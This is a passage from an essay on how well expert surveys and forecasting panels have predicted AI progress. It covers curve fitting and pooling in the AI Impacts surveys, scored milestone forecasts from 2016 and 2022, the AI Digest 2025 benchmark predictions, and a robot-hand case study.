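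where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. The chance of HLMI within t years is the area under f from 0 to t. A computer searches for the k and θ whose curve comes closest to the three answers, by making the sum of the squared differences in probability as small as possible.

A respondent whose answers exactly matched the medians on the fixed-probabilities form would give a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A curve with k = 1 and θ = 28.9 years matches the middle answer but misses the other two. With k at about 1.6 and θ at about 15.5 years, the curve nearly passes through all three points.

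| Within | Respondent's answer | Curve with k = 1, θ = 28.9 | Curve with k = 1.6, θ = 15.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10% | 15.9% | 9.4% |
| 20 years | 50% | 50.0% | 50.3% |
| 50 years | 90% | 82.3% | 89.5% |
| Sum of squared differences | | 0.0094 | 0.00007 |

The better curve also implies probabilities the respondent never stated, such as 24% within 10 years and 82% within 40. The median answers on the fixed-years form were 10% and 50% for the same periods.

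Many real answers fit less well, because a gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers and so can match two points exactly but usually not three. Adamczewski found that the curve then tends to miss the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave HLMI a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which cut the chance of it taking longer from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000. The squared difference barely penalises this error, because a gap of ten percentage points counts the same near 100% as near 50%. Adamczewski recommends a measure called log loss, which penalises false near-certainty much more heavily, and he also tried more flexible curves that pass through all three points.

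He estimates that the original method fits more than 15% of the respondents extremely badly. Correcting this hardly changed the combined forecast, probably because most of the other fits were acceptable, but he admits he doesn't fully understand why the effect was so small.

### From many curves to one

The organisers then take the mean of the respondents' probabilities for each year. If three respondents' curves give 5%, 10% and 90% for 2050, the combined curve gives 35%, whereas a median would give 10%.

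Averaging probabilities limits the influence of extreme answers, since nobody can go below 0% or above 100%. Averaging the years instead would not work, because a few people wrote enormous numbers. On the fixed-probabilities form, the mean wait until a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, while the median was 20.

But using the mean also spreads the combined curve over more years, because a minority who expect HLMI soon raise it early on and a minority of doubters lower it later. The curve's slow rise therefore reflects disagreement between respondents as well as each person's own uncertainty. Adamczewski's preferred analysis uses the median, along with his flexible curves, and adds answers to a similar question about automating all occupations.

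| Answers used | Combined by | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks (HLMI) | mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations | mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, with equal weight | median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Grace and colleagues published 2116 for occupations, slightly later than his 2110.)

Adamczewski's analysis of the same survey answers moves the even-chance year from 2047 to 2073. Most of the change comes from including the question about occupations, since he reports that his method and the original one give very similar even-chance years when the two questions are kept separate. The choice between mean and median matters more at the ends of the curve. He has moderate confidence in combining the questions but very little that the median is the better choice, so he doesn't claim to have found the correct year. The 2047 figure also depends on choices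 that a competent analyst could have made differently.

He also objects to how people read the published graphs, which show a narrow band around the combined curve. The band shows how precisely the sample estimates the average, so it would get narrower with more respondents even if they disagreed just as much. In his own analysis, the middle half of respondents gave chances of full automation by 2048 ranging from 1% to 60%.

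### All tasks or all occupations

Automating every occupation sounds much like HLMI, which covers every task. AI Impacts defines it as the point when, for any occupation, somebody could build machines that carry it out better and more cheaply than people do. Both questions concern what is feasible, so slow adoption by employers can't explain a difference between them. These are the even-chance years from each round:

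| Round | Respondents | All tasks (HLMI) | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 | about 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

For the 2022 round, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gives 2059, while Grace and colleagues give 2060. Both describe the wait as 37 years, so the difference is probably rounding.

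An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task, it is hard to see why any occupation would remain beyond them for another 56 years. AI Impacts puts the two questions to different random groups, so the gap doesn't come from one group being more optimistic than the other. If the questions describe roughly the same event, at least one of the latest dates must be wrong by 28 years or more, whenever the event happens.

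Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. They point out that the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption, and the occupation question doesn't. Before answering the occupation question, people also have to think about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated. They may well choose a later date because they have just pictured the hardest case. If so, respondents were working out a date from whatever the questionnaire had brought to mind, since people who knew roughly when full automation would come would not move it by half a century because of a few preliminary questions.

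Respondents to the 2023 survey also answered a less direct question about how much of the progress towards human-level performance in their own area had happened since they started working in it. Extending that rate gave a median of 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for all occupations. This is closer to the HLMI estimate, but it assumes a constant rate of progress, and performance in one research area is a narrower target than every human task.

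The gap casts less doubt on trends in the answers than on the dates themselves. The wording of the main questions stayed nearly the same, so a move from 2047 to 2042 probably reflects a real change of opinion even if neither year is right. But between 2016 and 2022, the occupation date moved 28 years later while the HLMI date moved slightly earlier, so even the direction of a trend can depend on the question.

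Readers rarely see both dates. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and the other 13 gave neither.

### A forecast about colleagues' opinions

A dispute about another survey shows how the description of a result can change its meaning. For its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asks computer scientists, economists, other specialists and members of the public monthly questions about AI. For one question, reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute described three scenarios for AI progress by 2030, including one called "rapid", and asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario had most closely matched events. The average prediction for "rapid" was 23%, and the institute originally reported this as the probability the experts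 gave to rapid progress.

Critics objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose every panellist is certain that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid" and the rest will choose something slower. The average is 23%, although every panellist thinks there is no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid". Now suppose every panellist sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will. The average is again 23%, but here it is the probability that the panel will choose "rapid". Readers can't tell from the published figure which of these cases, or the many in between, produced it.

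In response, the institute changed the wording of both the report and the online announcement. According to the discussion thread *Introducing LEAP*, they now state the result as the share of panellists that the average expert expects to choose "rapid". The thread also credits a critic who writes as titotal with an important part in the correction. The data have not changed. The institute had an understandable reason to ask about votes, since there is no agreed test for which of three broadly described futures has come true, and a vote can at least be scored. However, this requires panellists to forecast their colleagues' opinions as well as AI.

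### The latest round and the age of its answers

AI Impacts presents its fourth round as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio.hu, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at the six venues in 2023. They received 2,052 responses (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake.

The organisers think that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the survey. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of leading laboratories. Including more laboratory staff in the survey would therefore probably have made the HLMI date earlier, though 25 interviews are too few to estimate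 by how much. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of a field may also overrepresent people who are optimistic about its potential, which would bias the date in the other direction.

Survey answers can miss recent evidence. Respondents may not have read a recent paper outside their specialty, and they can't have read results that a company hasn't published. New evidence can also arrive while a survey is open. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a panel survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the best AI systems could complete 1.5-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median expert predicted that this length would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a new model to its measurements. Only panellists who had not yet answered could take it into account.

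AI Impacts published the December 2024 answers in September 2026, about 21 months later. How much this delay matters depends on how quickly opinion was changing. The HLMI date moved five years earlier in the 14 months between the 2023 and 2024 rounds. At that pace, another 21 months would bring it to 2034 or 2035. But it had moved only a year or two between 2016 and 2022. The same researchers might now say 2042 or something close to 2035, and finding out would require a new survey.

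AI Impacts released the results of its 2023 survey more than a year before the paper appeared in a journal. In its FAQ, it defends the practice of releasing results before journal publication by saying that they are more interesting sooner.

### What pooling can and cannot correct

The main argument for asking many people is that their individual mistakes partly cancel. In a simplified model, each researcher's date is the true date plus an error that everyone shares plus an error of their own. If S is the typical size of the shared error, I that of the individual errors and n the number of respondents, then

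typical error of the average = √(S² + I²/n)

Suppose the shared error is 10 years and the individual errors are 20 years. A single researcher is typically wrong by about 22 years. The average of 43 people, the number in the 1989 chess poll, is wrong by about 10.5 years, and the average of the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question in 2023 is wrong by almost exactly 10. Asking a few dozen people instead of one halves the error, but asking 40 times as many reduces it by only about another half a year, because nearly all the remaining error is shared.

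A large sample does limit how much one enthusiast can change the result. If one of 1,714 respondents switched from 0% to 100% for some year, the combined probability would rise by only 0.06 percentage points. Someone who relied on Robert Hyatt alone for the date of the computer chess victory would have seen that date move as far as his opinion did when he changed his mind in 1993.

Wide disagreement among experts doesn't invalidate this argument. Sarma and colleagues report that one quarter of the experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous unsolved math problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%. Grace and colleagues note that such a spread limits how many individuals can be close to the truth, but that the average of many inaccurate forecasts can still be fairly accurate.

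Shared errors are the more serious problem. Researchers read the same papers and hear the same talks, so they can overlook the same development. A question's wording also causes a shared error, because everyone who gets the same version of the survey reads the same words. Surveying more people measures this error more precisely but doesn't remove it. Respondents may also all lack forecasting skill, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that specialists in other subjects have often forecast poorly.

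AI Impacts says in its FAQ that guessing is unavoidable. A government deciding how strictly to regulate AI is already guessing what AI will do, and many fairly well-informed guesses are often better than the unstated guess of the official who decides. That is a good reason to run the survey, but it gives much less support for trusting a particular year. AI Impacts recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates and sees little reason to think they are highly reliable.

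We can't tell from the answers alone how large the shared error is, because respondents can agree closely and still all be wrong. So far, the only way to measure it is to compare the survey's forecasts for short-term milestones with what happened.

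## How surveyed forecasts turned out

The AI Impacts survey covers narrow tasks as well as HLMI. The 2016 round included 32 of them, such as folding laundry, writing a high-school history essay and winning at Angry Birds. AI systems have since done some of these tasks and not others, so we can check the forecasts. Other organisations have more recently asked questions that can now be answered too.

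### The 32 milestones of 2016

Levermore (2023) scored the forecasts for the first five and a half years after the survey, using the median answers of respondents who had named the years by which each milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. He judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones by February 2023 and estimated that the respondents had expected about 9.

Respondents didn't give a probability for exactly five and a half years, so Levermore rounded down to the last one they had given. For example, the median answers gave AI a 10% chance of writing good Python code within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10, which he counted as 10%. His verdicts and his rounding lead to these numbers:

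| Probability counted | Milestones | Reached | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| Total | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives a Brier score of 0.21. (Four of the 24 milestones in the 10% row had a chance below 10%, but this hardly changes the score.)

The survey's score of about 0.21 beats the 0.25 one gets by always answering 50%. But answering 31% for every milestone would have scored 0.3125 × 0.6875, which is also about 0.21, and that would mean rating AI as likely to prove publishable theorems as to win at poker. So the respondents got the total about right but showed little skill at telling which tasks AI would do first.

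This comparison may be unfair to the experts, because nobody knew in 2016 that 31% would be the right number, and Levermore thinks his rounding made the experts' score 5–10% worse. We can avoid both problems by drawing straight lines between each task's three answers and reading off the probability at five and a half years. The probabilities then add up to 9.2 milestones, close to Levermore's estimate, but the Brier score is 0.22, no better than before. This method raises the probability for some tasks that AI did do, but it also raises it from 50% to 80% for Angry Birds, which AI did not do. The average of the 32 probabilities is 29%, which anyone could have worked out in 2016, and giving 29% to every milestone also scores 0.22.

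Sorting the milestones by how long the respondents expected to wait shows where they did have some skill:

| Median wait until a 50% chance | Milestones | Reached by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5.5 years | 8 | 4 |
| 6 to 8.5 years | 5 | 0 |
| 10 years | 15 | 6 |
| 20 years or more | 4 | 0 |

The surveyed experts correctly picked out four tasks that were much harder than the rest, such as writing a bestselling novel. For the other 28, the expected wait was a poor predictor of whether AI did the task. AI did 40% of the tasks they expected it to manage in ten years, but none of those they expected in six to eight and a half years.

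The mistakes also follow a pattern. The respondents gave AI at least an even chance of doing four tasks that it then didn't do: three video games and folding laundry. AI did six tasks that they thought unlikely, including writing Python code, transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions. Levermore likewise concludes that AI progressed faster than expected at text and code and slower at games and robotics. The survey took place in the year AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, so the respondents may have shared a mistaken expectation that AI would succeed at games next.

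Levermore also tested how the experts would have scored if they had been more or less optimistic about everything. Multiplying all their waits by 1.5 would have given a score of 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both figures), and dividing them by 1.5 would have given 0.29. Even a factor of 1.2 makes the score worse, at 0.25 for longer waits and 0.24 for shorter ones. The rounding exaggerates the effect, since the straight-line method gives about 0.23 for the longer waits and 0.25 for the shorter ones. But the score still gets worse in both cases, which supports the view that the experts were right about the overall pace.

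He then gave each task the dates of another task at random, which scored 0.31. He did this only once, and the result was worse than the average over all possible reshuffles of his rounded probabilities, which is about 0.27. The experts still beat that average, so they knew something about the order of the tasks. But they were more confident about the differences between tasks than their knowledge justified, which is why they didn't beat a constant forecast.

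### How much depends on the grader

Levermore first published a score of 0.19, in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*. He then changed his mind about two milestones, deciding that AI had not beaten the best players of the video game StarCraft and that it could explain its moves in a computer game. The number of milestones reached was still 10, but the score rose to 0.21. Nearly all of the increase came from the milestone about explaining moves, because the experts had given it only a 10% chance.

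In *Through a Glass Darkly* (June 2023), Scott Alexander graded the same milestones with the help of three judges. He counted 11 as reached, Levermore's 10 plus the high-school essay. Levermore had rejected that milestone because he knew of no essay written entirely by ChatGPT that had received high marks. Adding it to his list makes the experts' score 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.23 for forecasting 34% for every milestone, so whether the experts appear to have any skill can depend on how one milestone is graded. Levermore acknowledged this uncertainty with a 90% range of 7 to 15 for the number of milestones reached.

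Alexander's tables are also inconsistent. In his table for the 2016 forecasts, he dates the construction of new video views from existing footage to 2021 and human-level transcription to 2022, but in his table for the 2022 forecasts, he marks both as not yet achieved. He doesn't explain the difference, which may be a mistake.

Alexander concluded that the experts in 2016 had got the pace "just right", with six milestones arriving earlier than the median forecast and six later. The disputed pair are among the six early ones. His table also seems to contain at least seven late ones, because two milestones arrived a year after their median date and five others still hadn't arrived after theirs had passed. A stricter count would make the experts look slightly too optimistic. He was also impressed that only one milestone, Angry Birds, had missed the wide range of dates the experts gave for it,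 and the disputed pair don't affect that.

### The same questions in 2022

AI Impacts asked the same questions again in the summer of 2022. Only about 6% of the respondents had also taken part in 2016. This table shows the nine milestones that Alexander counted as reached when he graded the 2022 answers, along with Angry Birds:

| Milestone | Median forecast in 2016 | Median forecast in 2022 | Reached, according to Alexander |
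|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Group unfamiliar objects into classes | 2020–2021 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Sort much longer lists than in training | 2021 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026–2027 | 2022 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
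| Answer questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Win at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | not by June 2023 |

All nine milestones came earlier than the 2022 respondents expected. The respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so early. The 2016 respondents had been closer for most of these milestones, although they had six years less information.

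AI had reached three of the nine milestones before the 2022 survey began. The program Pluribus had beaten professional poker players in 2019, yet the typical respondent in 2022 put that milestone five years away. AI Impacts had kept such tasks on the list so that the survey rounds would stay comparable. This may have misled respondents, who could reasonably assume that a survey about the future wouldn't ask about the past and might therefore have read the question as asking for something harder, though a few did answer zero years.

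That excuse doesn't apply to the next five milestones in the table. Alexander's judges credited these to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey closed. The median forecasts for them ranged from 4 to 10 years. Three months is well within the year that the survey's definition of "feasible" allows, so by that definition all five were already feasible when people answered. Respondents outside OpenAI couldn't have known about ChatGPT, but they forecast about the same wait for these tasks as for tasks that AI still couldn't do a year later.

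Not everyone accepts that ChatGPT did all five. Levermore agreed that AI had reached the sorting milestone, but his evidence was a specialised sorting algorithm rather than ChatGPT.

The count of nine milestones early and none late is weak evidence against the forecasts. Alexander was writing less than a year after the survey, and its earliest median date was 2024, so any milestone already reached had to be early and none could yet be late. The number of arrivals is more informative. On Alexander's list, 29 milestones were still unreached in the summer of 2022. If each had a 5% chance of arriving within the next ten months, we would expect one or two arrivals, but he counted six. Five of those came with the same product, however, so the respondents may have made one large mistake rather than five separate ones.

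Alexander also compared the order in which respondents expected AI to do the tasks with what it had done. The correlation was between 0.1 and 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Respondents in 2016 had also predicted the order poorly. Respondents in 2022 expected Angry Birds to come first, as those in 2016 nearly had, but nobody had reported an AI that played it at a superhuman level.

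### The fixed-distance hypothesis

Experts did well in 2016 but badly six years later, and Alexander suggests this is because they were not really forecasting dates in either year. When people have no firm view, they may choose a number of years that conveys how hard a problem sounds. A wait of about six years might mean "hard, but people are making progress", whether someone says it in 2016 or in 2022. If the milestone then arrives in 2023, the 2016 answer is wrong by about one year and the 2022 answer by about five.

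He got the idea from Platt's law, an old joke that human-level AI is always about 30 years away. Hsu's and Coulom's ten-year forecasts for Go also fit the pattern.

Repeating a survey can test the hypothesis. Suppose the median date for a milestone moves d years later between two rounds that are t years apart. The ratio d/t is 0 if respondents keep the same date and 1 if they keep the milestone the same number of years away. New evidence can also raise or lower the ratio, but some of this effect should cancel out over many unrelated tasks.

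Between 2016 and 2022, the median shift across the 32 milestones was three years, or half the time that had passed, a ratio of 0.5. Alexander concludes that the experts were about halfway between the two extremes. He uses the median because three milestones moved between 14 and 29 years earlier, which pulls the mean down to about one year.

But few milestones moved by three years. In Alexander's table, the forecast dates for 12 milestones moved five to eight years later, so those milestones stayed about as far away as before. Nine others moved by a year at most, eight of them going from "ten years" in 2016 to "five years" in 2022. So the habit of forecasting a milestone at a fixed distance seems strong for some tasks and absent for others, and "halfway" describes the average better than it describes the typical task.

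The answers also cluster on round numbers. The median wait was exactly five or ten years for 19 of the 32 milestones in 2016 and for 22 of them in 2022. We would expect this if people chose a wait that sounds reasonable, but also if they had a real opinion and didn't want to claim much precision, so it only weakly supports the hypothesis.

The later rounds count against the strong claim that respondents always place milestones the same number of years away. If they did, the 32 dates should have moved about one year later between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues found that 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and that the average date moved one year earlier, so the average wait shrank by about two years. The wait until an even chance of HLMI also fell, from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in the 2024 round, according to Portfolio.

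One way to reconcile these results is that researchers keep placing milestones a familiar number of years away until something dramatic makes them reconsider. Most of the change in the HLMI date came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, when ChatGPT was released. If so, a survey's dates are least reliable when researchers have had no recent reason to rethink them. It is hard to be sure from only four rounds, though, and researchers may have changed their minds because of the underlying progress rather than ChatGPT itself.

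If the experts chose by habit how far away to place each milestone, as the hypothesis suggests, the 2016 survey's good estimate of the total was partly luck, because the habitual distance happened to match the pace of progress in the following years. Levermore took the 2016 result as a reason to trust the survey's unresolved dates slightly more, but after the 2022 result that seems harder to justify for any particular date.

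### The 2023 round

Nobody seems to have published grades for the 2023 forecasts, and grading them well would be difficult at this point. Grace and colleagues reported at least an even chance by 2028 for several tasks, including building a payment website from scratch and writing a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's work. A grader in 2026 could count the tasks AI can already do but would have to leave many of the others undecided, as Alexander did in 2023.

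A grader could avoid this by scoring the chance of each milestone by a fixed date, whether or not AI has reached it, as Levermore did for 2016. The grader would have to go back to the curves for each task and decide again what counts as having done it. Grace and colleagues asked about the old tasks again whether or not AI had already done them, so the grader would also have to separate forecasts about the future from mistakes about what AI had already done.

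### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Questions with a fixed deadline and a published measurement are easier to score. At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest collected 421 people's predictions for the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, helped review the results.

Most of these respondents found the survey through AI Digest's social media posts and newsletter, so they were not a sample of leading researchers. About 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, but four fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, much earlier than the AI Impacts respondents did.

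Five questions were about the best score any AI system would achieve on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. Two others were about company revenue and public concern. The starting values in parentheses include OpenAI's o3 results, which became public around the time the survey opened.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
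| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

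Benchmark scores rose a lot in 2025, and the median forecaster expected most of that rise. The largest error was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents had assumed that companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a test of hacking skills. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high.

The RE-Bench forecast may have been less accurate than its near-perfect result suggests. The score of 1.13 comes from testing Gemini 3 Pro on five of the benchmark's seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have scored higher if tested, which would have made the forecast too low. OSWorld scores are also hard to compare over time because the benchmark's developers changed most of its tasks in July.

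Revenue was nearly twice the forecast. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents said they expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8. Respondents were more optimistic about AI than most researchers but still underestimated how much customers would pay for it. However, they overestimated how many Americans would see technology as the country's main problem, so they weren't too cautious about all of AI's effects.

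The surveyed forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%, but three questions about one company are far too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy. A fourth question, about persuasion, has no score because OpenAI dropped that category during the year.

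Respondents could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the seven numerical questions, about 77% of these ranges contained the result, which is good calibration. The share varied from 87% for SWE-bench Verified to 58% for revenue. Only about a third of the respondents who answered each question gave a usable range, and they were probably the more careful ones.

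We can't tell from the survey whether the respondents are right about HLMI. Those who expected it by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but neither group was significantly more accurate. A person can also expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think benchmarks have little to do with automating every human task.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

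The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has run only since June 2025, so few of its forecasts can be checked yet. The clearest early case is a question about the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the median expert on the panel predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

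After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The benchmark's organisers keep adding new problem sets, and later scores on those may be lower, but the institute says its question will resolve at 33% or higher regardless. The typical expert had expected this to take AI about five years, but it happened almost immediately.

A reader's comment under the institute's article makes the jump look smaller. The set contained only 15 hard problems, so 33% means five correct answers. At the time of the survey, four models had solved one problem each, so the best score was about 7%. Between them they had solved three different problems, and GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before. With so few problems, luck matters too. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get at least five of 15 right about one time in twenty,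 and testing more models raises the chance that at least one will. The forecast was probably too low, but by less than this result suggests.

The question also shows how a survey can go wrong on a subject its respondents know well. A score of 14% would have meant two correct answers out of 15, twice the best score at the time, so it may have felt like a bold forecast. But benchmark scores often rise quickly once models begin to solve some of the problems. Several AI Digest respondents used this argument for SWE-bench Verified and forecast too high a score as a result.

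The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizons for the end of 2026 also look low, since a new model had almost reached them before the survey closed in May. These two cases are not a fair sample of the panel's work, because people notice a forecast that fails within weeks but overlook one that is on course until its deadline. Most of the panel's questions concern 2030 or 2040, and those forecasts may turn out quite differently.

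### Experts and superforecasters

The best comparison so far between experts, who know the subject, and superforecasters, who have forecast accurately on other subjects, comes from a 2022 tournament. Both groups answered the same questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. Their accuracy was nearly identical on the 38 questions that have resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. However, both groups underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, and the superforecasters gave the actual results less than half the probability that the experts did.

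Knowing more about AI therefore seems to have helped with AI questions, but not enough to make the forecasts good. Individual members of both groups also failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the existing trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

The choice of questions partly explains this. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and it is hard to forecast those more accurately than a simple rule does. The rules would presumably have done worse on sudden breakthroughs, where there is no trend to extend.

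Superforecasters earn their reputation on political and economic questions, where caution usually helps because most dramatic things don't happen by the deadline. That caution may have hurt their forecasts about AI. In the panel of 2025 and 2026, superforecasters and experts usually give similar answers, and when they differ, the experts mostly expect faster progress. But the Forecasting Research Institute reported that in the spring of 2026 the superforecasters' median year for AGI was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. So superforecasters are not reliably more cautious about AI.

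The forecasting site Metaculus gives more weight to users who have been accurate before. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the site, 56 of them about AI. The forecasts did much better than a formula based only on how often similar things had happened before. But the advantage was smaller for AI questions, at 0.88 points compared with 1.25 for all questions. AI may be harder to predict, or the site's questions about it may be harder.

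Even these forecasters have been inconsistent about distant milestones. They first predicted a weak form of general AI for 2055. Their date moved to 2033 after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, then gradually moved back by about 15 years for no clear reason. It moved earlier again in April 2022, when Google published a paper on a larger language model. At least one of the earlier dates must have been wrong by many years.

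Accuracy on short-term questions may be weak evidence of accuracy on long-term ones. In the 2022 tournament, people who were more accurate on the resolved questions did not hold noticeably different views about the risks of the coming century from people who were less accurate. Levermore's question about distant forecasts therefore remains open, and the tournament's next large set of answers isn't due until 2030.

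## What one technical paper can show about an unsolved problem

Surveyed researchers have been poor at predicting which tasks AI will do first. A technical paper is more specific because it reports a result on one problem. Some papers solve part of a problem and leave a gap that readers can identify. For example, the networks in the 2014 papers on Go picked good moves but didn't look ahead. Readers of such papers may expect the full solution too early. Other papers report that current systems fail at a task, often with a reason why they should keep failing, and may lead readers to expect a solution too late.

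### From a result to a date

To forecast from a partial result, a reader starts with what the experiment showed and under what conditions, because the headline is often broader than the test. The reader then lists what the system still lacks and checks whether somebody has already built those parts for another purpose. In Go, the missing part was tree search, which had existed for years. If a part doesn't exist, more computing power or data may supply it. The best evidence that they will is a series of results that keeps improving as researchers add more of either. The forecast also depends on who has the money and a reason to spend it on the remaining work.

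The chance of solving a problem depends heavily on how many parts are missing, because all of them are needed. Suppose each part has a 60% chance of arriving within five years, independently of the others. A problem that lacks one part then has a 60% chance of being solved in that time, and a problem that lacks four has a 13% chance (0.6⁴). A reader who overlooks one of the four would estimate 22%. But the parts may not be independent, and if one advance can supply several of them, 13% is too low.

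### OpenAI's robot hand

In October 2019, OpenAI showed a humanoid robot hand solving a Rubik's cube. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI trained a neural network, entirely in simulation, to control the hand. Because no simulation matches a real hand and cube exactly, a program kept varying the simulated physics, including the size and mass of the cube, and widened the variation as the network improved. A network that could handle all these simulated cubes had a good chance of handling the real one.

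The network learned to turn the cube and its faces, while standard software worked out which moves would solve the puzzle. For the tests, the team had the hand scramble a solved cube, which takes the same skill as solving a scrambled one. The full sequence had 43 moves, 26 of them turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube. The team ran ten trials with each version:

| Version | Source of the face angles | Average moves completed | Half the sequence | Full sequence |
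|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks of training | sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Months of training (XL) | sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Months of training (XXL) | sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Months of training (XXL) | cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The full sequence was close to the hardest possible case, since almost every cube can be solved in fewer than 26 turns. But the best results depended on a special cube that measured the angles of its faces. When the system used cameras to measure them instead, it never finished the sequence, even though the team had cut a corner off each centre sticker to make the angles easier to see.

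More training helped a lot, so a reader could reasonably have expected a robot hand to solve cubes reliably within a few years. General manipulation, or handling arbitrary objects in unfamiliar places, was much further away. Each network had learned a single task in a simulation engineers had built for it, and the real hand worked inside a cage with fixed cameras and a motion-capture system. The experiments gave no reason to think that more practice with cubes would teach the hand to load a dishwasher. Akkaya and colleagues did not claim it would, and called building robots as versatile as humans a remaining "grand challenge".

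OpenAI had the means to continue its robotics research but stopped in October 2020. Outsiders learned of this in July 2021, when co-founder Wojciech Zaremba mentioned it on a podcast. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, he said that a lack of data had held the team back. He also believed in the team's approach and thought OpenAI would have continued if it had been a robotics company. So a reader who had correctly judged what remained unsolved could still have been wrong about who would keep working on it.

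### Robot manipulation in 2026

General manipulation has no agreed test, but chores in unfamiliar homes are a sensible one. In September 2026 the robotics company Figure reported that its humanoid robots had completed 56% of their attempts to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes they had never seen. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that nobody outside the company has reviewed these figures. Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Anyone who took the 2019 result as a sign that general manipulation would arrive within five years was therefore wrong.

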